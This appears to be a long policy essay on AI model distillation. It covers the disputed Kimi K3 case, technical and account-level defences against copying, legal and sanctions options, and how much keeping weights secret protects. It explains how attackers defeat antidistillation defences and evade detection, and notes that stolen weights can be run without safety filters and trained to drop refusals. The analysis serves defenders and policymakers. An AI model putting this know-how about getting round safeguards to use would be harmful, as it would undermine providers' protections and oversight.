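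The final training run also uses only part of a company's compute. According to Epoch, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. If, to use invented numbers, the final run took a fifth of a company's compute and distillation cut that run's compute by two-thirds, the company would save only about 13% of its total. It would save more if the teacher's outputs also let it skip some experiments.

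The tenfold gap is only between Anthropic and two of the smaller Chinese companies. Alibaba, a large cloud provider, may have considerably more compute than either, and smuggled or rented chips could narrow the gap further.

Even so, a several-fold saving would be important. It fits the pattern of a student doing well on the skills its examples cover and falling behind elsewhere, and Epoch expects larger savings for companies that want only narrow abilities. But the estimate is too rough to show whether distillation is the "main reason", as the US official says, or "one factor", as people close to the developers say. Epoch finds distillation a more convincing explanation for catching up than inventing better methods or copying published ones. That gives some support to the official's view, though Epoch thinks total compute matters more than any of the three.

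### Did Claude Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 is the best test of the stronger claims because it came closer to the leading American models than earlier Chinese models had, and because the US government has named the model it was allegedly distilled from. Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16, 2026, and described it as competitive with Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others hadn't expected a Chinese model to get that close for another six months, according to another Fortune (2026) article.

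Within a week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory also says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. AI researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

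The dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 played a major role in K3. The US government restricted exports of Fable 5 on June 12, according to eWeek, and Anthropic then shut off access for everyone, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. The restriction came 34 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. Fable 5 was available again by July 16, but Moonshot would have had even less time to train K3 on any answers it collected after the shutdown. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help Moonshot's later models.

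Pretraining a model of K3's size takes weeks or months, so Fable 5's answers can hardly have shaped most of it, but they could have shaped late fine-tuning. If Moonshot had collected 20 billion tokens from Fable 5, as many as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, they would have cost $1 million at the list price of $50 per million output tokens. Training on them would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations if K3 uses 100 billion parameters for each token (an invented figure, nearly three times that of DeepSeek's V3). A thousand chips, each running as fast as those used to train V3, would finish in about ten hours.

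Moonshot had enough money and computing time to add this data in the last few weeks. The harder part would have been choosing prompts, filtering the answers, checking that they improved the model, and then repeating or adjusting the reinforcement learning that normally follows. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the easiest to learn from. A rushed addition might have improved a few skills, but it couldn't have replaced the months of work before it.

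Anthropic's September report gives the government's claim limited support. It states that one distillation case involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the case could date from before or after K3's release. Publishing the dates of the exchanges in that case would help settle the question.

K3's results don't identify a teacher either. The Decoder reports that the model is weak in mathematics and cyber skills, but too little reinforcement learning could explain both. Moonshot credits its own new architecture, which it claims delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. "Intelligence" is not a standard unit, but an improvement of that size, if real, would be comparable to the lower end of Epoch's several-fold saving from distillation.

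Older Claude models are more plausible teachers. Anthropic reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges nearly five months before K3 appeared, so Moonshot had plenty of time to use them. The exchanges also covered the programming and agent skills that Moonshot advertised in K3. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, older Claude models probably contributed to K3, even if Fable 5 didn't. Lambert estimates that the exchanges contained 34 to 85 billion tokens, which is enough to help with post-training but doesn't explain how Moonshot built the base model or got its reinforcement learning to work.

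## Can a provider prevent copying through outputs?

A rival can train on the same text that customers pay to read and use, so no provider can rule out distillation while it sells access to its model. It can make its outputs less useful for training or try to withhold them from suspected distillers, but both approaches can make the product worse for honest customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to withhold the reasoning trace, because a worked solution usually teaches a student model more than a bare answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities. Claude Code's source code, leaked in March 2026, revealed that Anthropic's API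 added made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions in some sessions, presumably so that a student trained on the records would learn to use tools that don't exist.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student model can learn from what commercial models still reveal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems and the harder competition problems in MATH. The table gives the scores as percentages. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the paper, which used an open teacher model that shows its full reasoning.

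| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Text from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Text from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| Full traces from an open 7-billion-parameter model | 57 | 15.2 |

On GSM8K, the student learned almost as much from the commercial models' text as from the open model's full traces. The paper calls this text "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another, so these scores don't cleanly show how much protection a summary gives. Allouah and colleagues also compared the formats directly. Summaries raised the student's scores considerably, though less than full traces did, and final answers alone were generally less useful.

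The GSM8K gains probably overstate how much ability the student acquired. A model that scores below 1% on school arithmetic is probably failing to answer in the expected form, and a model trained on bare answers learns to give a number without showing its work. The commercial text was clearly enough to teach a small model to show its steps. On MATH, training on that text added only 1 to 5 points over training on bare answers.

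Hiding the trace doesn't protect the answers. A developer can still use them as reference answers for reinforcement learning, or have the provider's model grade a student model's attempts. Allouah and colleagues also cite a method that trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers. Hiding the trace also takes away one way for honest customers to check how the model reached its conclusion.

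### Spoiling the trace as training data

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the full reasoning trace but making it bad training material. The method changes how the teacher samples each token, favouring plausible tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a rival will use, so it estimates this effect with a small stand-in model called a proxy.

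1. The provider works out which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen task, such as mathematics. It saves a second copy of the proxy with that change.
2. Before each token, both copies of the proxy compute a probability for every token the teacher could write next.
3. The teacher becomes more likely to choose tokens that the worsened copy rates more highly than the original does, and less likely to choose the others.

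The adjusted probability of a token $x$ is

$$\tilde p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\mathcal T}(x)+\lambda\,\frac{\log p_{P'}(x)-\log p_P(x)}{\epsilon}\Bigr)$$

Here $p_{\mathcal T}$ is the teacher's probability, $p_P$ is the original proxy's and $p_{P'}$ is the worsened copy's. The symbol $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the proxy, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the added term is −0.3 for the first and +0.5 for the second. At temperature 1, their probabilities become about 0.40 and 0.60, so the second token is now more likely.

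With the worsened copy, the provider can score every possible token by running the two copies once, which takes far less computation than simulating a training step for each token. This works for small changes to the weights because if training on a token would push the proxy's weights in a harmful direction, pushing them in that direction makes the token more likely.

A provider could also spoil its traces by making the teacher's choices more random, but this makes its answers much less accurate. In Savani and colleagues' tests, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its traces made the student worse than it was before training on them. With antidistillation sampling, the traces had this effect while the teacher still got 70% of the answers right.

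Allouah and colleagues tested a milder setting with the same teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They also tried a defence that needs less compute, which blends the teacher's probabilities with a small model's so that the teacher avoids text only a strong model would be likely to write. For each defence, they trained one student on all traces equally and another with more weight on the traces that seemed most useful.

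| Test and defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Selective student | Generation time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, blending | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85× |
| MATH, blending | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33× |

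Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's GSM8K score by 23 points but the selective student's by only about 5, which is no more than the teacher lost. With this protection, honest customers would get 40% more wrong answers and wait almost three times as long for responses. On MATH, the answers would lose less accuracy, but the wait would be no shorter.

These scores don't measure the damage to the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can make a model switch languages partway through an English problem, or reach the right answer through meaningless fragments. Allouah and colleagues had Claude grade how easily a reader could check each trace, and the blending method did better.

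They also looked at another team's method, which rewrites a trace after the model finishes it. That team had reported that the student's score on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. But in the training data the team released, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. The method had mostly removed the reasoning, which a provider can do more simply by hiding it.

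### Simpler changes to the answers

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine versions of simpler defences. Jiang used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and trained the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang had another model paraphrase the answers at three strengths, replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, cut them off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, or removed the working.

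Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, cutting the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4%. The same defence didn't hurt its programming, probably because finished code already shows most of the solution. Across the other combinations of defence and test, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score. With the heaviest paraphrasing, it did slightly better in mathematics than with no defence.

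Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones mainly hurt the student model's conversational ability, lowering its score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. A provider that gave all its users this many wrong answers would lose its customers long before it deterred a rival from copying its model.

The student was already a capable model, so a score that barely changed doesn't prove that it learned much from the altered answers. The teacher and student also came from the same family. But Jiang's student trained on every answer it received, and a developer who filtered the answers could only do better.

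### What the attacker can do

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without specifying the attacker. In their paper, written for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, they specify how many requests the attacker can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and receive. In most earlier tests, the attacker sent one request per prompt and trained the student model on every answer unchanged.

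A retest of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 GSM8K problems and five strengths that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. At every strength, basic cleaning of the collected text, which needs no further requests, made training on the traces better than no training. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three weakest strengths. When the attacker could use an extra input option and also send more requests, the student came close to full recovery at all five. Some APIs offer this option, though Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models.

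It is reasonable to assume that an attacker will make extra requests, because the defence forces honest customers to make them too. If a teacher is right 70% of the time, a customer who retries every failed problem needs at least 1.4 attempts per problem on average. Libon and colleagues allowed the attacker as many attempts as such a customer, and at the stronger settings this was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

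Further training may also undo the damage a defense does to a student model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests antidistillation sampling on a student with half a billion parameters and concludes that the defense breaks easily after reinforcement learning.

All these experiments used small student models, and most used mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to spot. Altered answers might do more harm in open-ended work that an attacker can't check automatically. But the evidence so far suggests that these defences make copying harder without preventing it.

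### Finding the accounts

A provider can spare most honest customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) designed such a defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. For flagged accounts, the model switches at random among four styles, such as dense jargon or starting down a wrong path and then correcting itself. The final answers mostly stay correct, so the distiller may not notice until the student model trained on them performs badly. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that the defence made student models from several families perform worse and added little computation, but they assume that the provider already knows which accounts to flag.

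Preventing copying through outputs is difficult because a single request for training data can look exactly like an ordinary question. Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. CyberInsider also lists round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several internet addresses.

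A large campaign can avoid standing out by spreading its traffic across many accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts Anthropic's claim, in its June letter about Alibaba, that 28.8 million exchanges came from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. The traffic was probably uneven, but with an average that low, a limit on each account isn't enough, and the provider also has to work out that thousands of accounts belong together.

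Blocking accounts one at a time doesn't help much either. Anthropic says new accounts replace banned ones, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made both harder to classify. The agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across all of them may look small to each.

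### Altering answers in secret

The agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the options as less thorough reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a change of style. CyberInsider mentions sending the requests to a weaker model. If the provider has flagged a customer by mistake, these changes do less harm than wrong answers would.

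According to Hsiao (2026) in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, the advice applies to requests that the provider has identified with high confidence as malicious. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder that the answers were degraded, since a distiller who knew could switch to another account. But the agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

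When distillers are rare, a provider will find it hard to identify them with high confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. For nine in ten to belong to distillers instead, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 honest customers.

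Honest customers who resemble distillers, such as companies with heavy automated use or researchers running benchmarks, are most at risk. They can complain if the provider suspends their accounts by mistake, but if it secretly gives them worse answers, they may blame the model, publish misleading test results or rely on weaker work without knowing it. SecureWorld points out that now the recommendation is public, any heavy user can reasonably wonder whether they are being given worse answers.

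A provider that secretly alters its answers may not fool distillers for long. The agencies say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect altered answers, and automatically switch to another source when a provider blocks them. A company that compares answers from several accounts is more likely to notice a change than a customer with only one.

### A market larger than distillation

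The accounts are hard to eliminate because distillers are only some of the buyers. Leading American providers don't offer their models in mainland China, but many people there are willing to pay for them. Uren, drawing on researcher Zilan Qian's profile of this grey market, lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers. Intermediaries get them past checks on location, payment and identity, and some charge 70% to 90% less than the official price.

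The discounts come partly from shared subscriptions and free trial credits. Some sellers also charge for a leading model while secretly using a cheaper one, and some sell their customers' requests and the model's answers to Chinese developers as training data. A developer can therefore get a provider's outputs without holding an account or sending a single request. (It also risks buying answers from a weaker model than the label suggests.)

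This weakens detection based on how people use a model. A student's request for homework help looks ordinary even if the reseller later sells the conversation. To stop that supply, the provider would have to find and block the reseller, along with its ordinary customers, and another seller could replace it. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of withdrawing the model from everyone.

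Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, warned in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that many ways of tightening checks would also flag legitimate activity and hinder paying customers. She wants companies to favour measures, such as sharing information about threats, that also help against other misuse.

### Is distillation illegal?

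US intellectual property law fits distillation poorly, though American companies and officials often call it theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the main legal options.

**Copyright** generally doesn't protect a model's answers, because US law requires a human author. If it did, AI companies would gain control over how other people use text that none of their employees wrote. Copyright does protect the developer's software code, but a distiller never sees that code.

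**Patents** protect inventions such as a particular training method. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy the patented method used to produce them, and the leading AI companies haven't claimed that it does.

**Trade secret law** fits better, but it requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and a provider sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. The provider's best argument is that someone using thousands of false accounts can learn more than any ordinary customer could. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* when it let a company sue over the mass collection of its online insurance quotes, but that case also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software.

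Sokhansanj thinks the argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning traces, and wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek extracted "reasoning outputs" could be such evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published the outputs. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's secret training data, a court might treat that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

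Contract law is simpler because providers' terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A provider can close the account of a customer who does this and could sue for breach. But it first has to identify the company behind a false name, and a developer that bought conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

### When evading a block becomes a crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. It is mainly a law against hacking, and a distiller with a valid account doesn't break in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information doesn't violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a provider's terms of service therefore generally doesn't violate the Act by itself.

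The legal case changes if a company that the provider has cut off returns under false names or with someone else's credentials. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions under the Act. The defendants had entered other people's details on a public state website to get past its identity check and collect protected records. By analogy, a distiller's offence would be evading the block, whatever it later did with the answers.

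This gives providers a legal reason to block accounts even when the distillers soon return, because each evasion strengthens the case against them. As far as Sokhansanj's account shows, no court has yet settled the question for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* acknowledges that prosecutors would also struggle to bring anyone in China to trial.

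### What Washington has done

The White House set out its policy in a memorandum in April 2026, shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House promised to share information with AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns and help the companies coordinate against them. It also promised to help develop best practices and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed to exploring measures without committing to take any.

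Michael Kratsios, the memorandum's author, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Sokhansanj also favours measures aimed at fraudulent access. He suggests a limited exemption from antitrust law so that competing AI companies can share information about suspicious accounts without fear of prosecution for collusion.

Congress has considered going further. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. In July, Sokhansanj still described it as a bill that had passed the committee.

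### The argument over sanctions

Just Security argues that technical defences can't change a distiller's incentives. A company that gets caught loses some accounts and keeps the data, so it has every reason to try again. The article proposes increasing the pressure in stages, with clear conditions for lifting it:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and normally refuse licences to export American technology to them.
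2. The president would bar US cloud companies from selling them computing power for AI training, and freeze the US assets of individuals and resellers involved in the campaigns.
3. If the companies continued, the government would impose full sanctions on them and could punish foreign cloud companies that helped them.

Sanctions like these could hurt Chinese developers even if they didn't stop distillation, because those developers need advanced chips and cloud computing. Alibaba is particularly exposed because it has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States, as Anthropic pointed out in its letter to senators.

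The main objection is that China can retaliate. It controls much of the world's supply of some critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths itself. According to Uren, Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Because it held back, the threat of listing is unlikely to deter anyone much.

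Blacklisted companies can also adapt. Just Security notes that some have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that Chinese developers have used data centres in Southeast Asia to get around earlier restrictions. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation.

Zhipu's record supports that doubt. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If the September advisory is right, Zhipu still collected billions of tokens from American models after the listing. The listing is an imperfect test of the staged approach, because it wasn't a response to distillation and offered Zhipu no reward for avoiding it.

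## Does this make weight secrecy less decisive?

Weight secrecy is decisive when it settles who has a capability: whoever holds the file has it, and everyone else goes without. The argument that it no longer does so has four premises:

1. Outsiders can reach comparable capability without the weights.
2. They can reach it soon enough to matter.
3. These outsiders include the ones that companies and governments worry about.
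4. They can afford it.

If all four premises are true of the same ability and the same outsider, a company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose its advantage. TinyZero's $30 training run and Kimi K3's benchmark scores each support one premise, but they don't show that the premises hold together, because nobody could have built Kimi K3 for $30.

### Comparable at what?

When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited tests by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed a large gap between K3 and the most capable American models in the hardest part of ExploitBench, where a model has to make the target run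 any code the attacker chooses. The American models managed this in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, came closer. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 54.4% to 78.0%, and completed 130 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out, an attacker needs both skills, because finding a flaw doesn't provide a way to use it.

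Experts and policymakers still disagree about how much of this closeness comes from copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on competition with China, finds that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Toner told the Senate that distillation can't be used to steal a whole model and is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want sanctions on the companies involved but accept that the size of the effect is unclear. They also warn that copying could make China's independent abilities look greater than they are.

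The first premise doesn't depend on who is right, because an ability a rival develops through its own reinforcement learning also reduces what weight secrecy protects. The premise holds for many separate skills but is weaker for long, difficult tasks, where the best open-weight models still fall well short of the best closed ones.

### Four to eight months behind

The second premise depends partly on the delay, which several groups have measured by finding which closed model an open-weight model matches. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with American models on general ability and cyber skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the same model on short tasks and long simulated attacks. The most recent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3.

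| Source, 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

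Epoch's figure for general ability can also give a longer delay. In May, the average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the frontier had been rising about 14 points a year. At that speed, it takes

$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12 \approx 7\text{ months}$$

to cover the gap, rather than four.

The two figures differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. If the frontier had instead risen smoothly from GPT-5's score at 14 points a year, it would have passed 151.6 in mid-September, seven months before Kimi K2.6. The shorter figure measures the age of the closed model that an open one has caught up with, and the longer one measures how long the frontier, at its usual speed, would take to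 advance by the present gap.

All these lags are measured between release dates. A company has its best model for some time before releasing it, so its actual lead over open-weight models is longer than the public figures.

The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, argues that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the model was strong at building complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Barry's index gives a longer lag of six to seven months. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that reaches the beginning of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos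 Preview but less well. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing model, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

### What a few months buy

A short lead is most valuable where being first matters. A company can charge more for the best model until a rival matches it. Defenders can use a restricted model to repair software before attackers have anything similar. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. UK AISI calls the lag preparation time, and found that it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but had since shrunk.

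That time is useful only if the fixes reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so fixing more flaws can also give them more to work from, unless updates arrive faster.

A lead also offers little protection against someone who needs only a certain level of ability. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. American companies had better models, but that didn't prevent the breaches.

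However, a lead could become more valuable if companies use their best models to speed up AI research. Epoch AI thought in April that this effect was small but would probably grow within a few years, and that it could widen the gap even if each side's share of compute stayed the same. Wildeford and Bearman argue that the same process can also help a country that narrows the gap by copying, since it can then use its better models to improve its own research. In either case, a few months' lead would matter more than it does for a product that rivals improve at a steady rate.

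### Who can do it, and at what price

Very few organisations can bring a model close to the frontier themselves, because they need a lot of compute even with a rival's outputs.

Everyone else can reach near-frontier ability by downloading the models those few organisations release. Running a downloaded model is often cheaper than using a closed one. UK AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, these tasks cost an average of $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For another pair, the averages were $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

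The third and fourth premises are therefore true for most people only because a developer with a large budget gives away its weights. That developer may stop. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases and that Meta had changed its plans more than once. The House Homeland Security Committee says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Nobody can take back the weights that people already have, but those models would fall further behind as the frontier advanced.

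### Stolen weights and copied outputs

Even where copied outputs are good enough, they aren't equivalent to the weights.

| | Stolen weights | Copied outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model, including abilities the provider blocks | Whatever the prompts bring out and the student manages to learn |
| Delay | Days or weeks to transfer the file, after gaining access | Weeks or months to collect answers, filter them and train |
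| Compute | Enough to run the model | Enough to train a student model and run it |
| Skill | A break-in or an insider, then engineers who can run an unfamiliar model | Choosing prompts, filtering answers and continuing the training |
| Visibility | The provider may notice the transfer but can't see later use | The provider sees the requests, though often under false names |
| Safeguards | The provider's filters stay behind, and the thief can train away refusals | The filters limit what the copier can collect, but the student may have few safeguards |

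A three-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3's weights, takes just under three days to transfer at 100 megabits per second. A thief who uses a tenth of that speed to avoid attention needs four weeks, which gives the company much longer to notice the transfer. The thief gains the advantage as soon as the transfer finishes, while a distiller still has to train a model and find out whether it works.

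The difference is greatest for dangerous abilities. Providers train models to refuse some requests, but they also check inputs and outputs with separate filters that aren't part of the weights. A distiller can't train on answers that a filter blocks, but a thief can run the model without the filter. UK AISI and CAISI switched off these safeguards when they tested the American models, so the success in 20 of 41 tasks is closer to what a thief would get than to what a customer sees.

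### A stolen model makes a better teacher

Better distillation methods make weight secrecy less important for a model that anyone can query, but they also increase the damage from a theft. A thief can use the stolen model as a teacher with no usage limits, no hidden reasoning and no account that the provider can close. The thief can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible token, including in text that the student writes, which permits on-policy distillation.

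The thief wouldn't need thousands of false accounts, and the amount of text they could generate would depend only on their hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each server can produce 5,000 tokens per second by answering many prompts at once. Fifty servers would then take less than five days to produce 100 billion tokens, about as many as Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected from Claude.

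A thief who has the original model might still want a distilled student. A smaller student can serve more users on the same chips. It also has different weights, so finding a copy would be less direct proof of theft than finding the original file. The thief could instead continue training the stolen model, which avoids the losses of distillation.

### Models that outsiders cannot query

Outsiders can copy a model's outputs only if they can query it. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, others have to steal the weights or develop similar abilities themselves. Weight secrecy therefore matters more for an unreleased model than for one the public can query.

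Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came close to this case. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. That ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model from general release in April 2026. Selected organisations received access through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others as partners. When a provider knows all its customers, a distiller can't hide behind thousands of false accounts, although a careless partner could still leak the model's answers.

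*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a June 12 letter in which the US government restricted two models that Anthropic had already released, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The requirement applied to access to the models as well as to the models themselves, so the government was restricting outputs in much the same way as weights.

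Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

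Uren thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models. A provider can completely prevent distillation from a model's outputs this way, but it gives up most of the model's income and usefulness.

Withholding a model doesn't stop rivals from developing the same abilities, as GLM-5.3 showed within months. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying "Scaling post-training is all we did". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. If the US agencies' accusations against Z.ai are right, answers from earlier Claude and GPT models may have helped with its general programming. But Mythos Preview had never been on general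 sale, so its answers were an unlikely source for the cyber skills.

Developers can also produce such skills without planning to. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. The skills came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently, and every leading developer trains its models in these areas. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. With their usual lag behind the frontier added, rivals might have needed a year or more to match it. Anthropic's assessment was that the secrecy and restricted access gained about five months.

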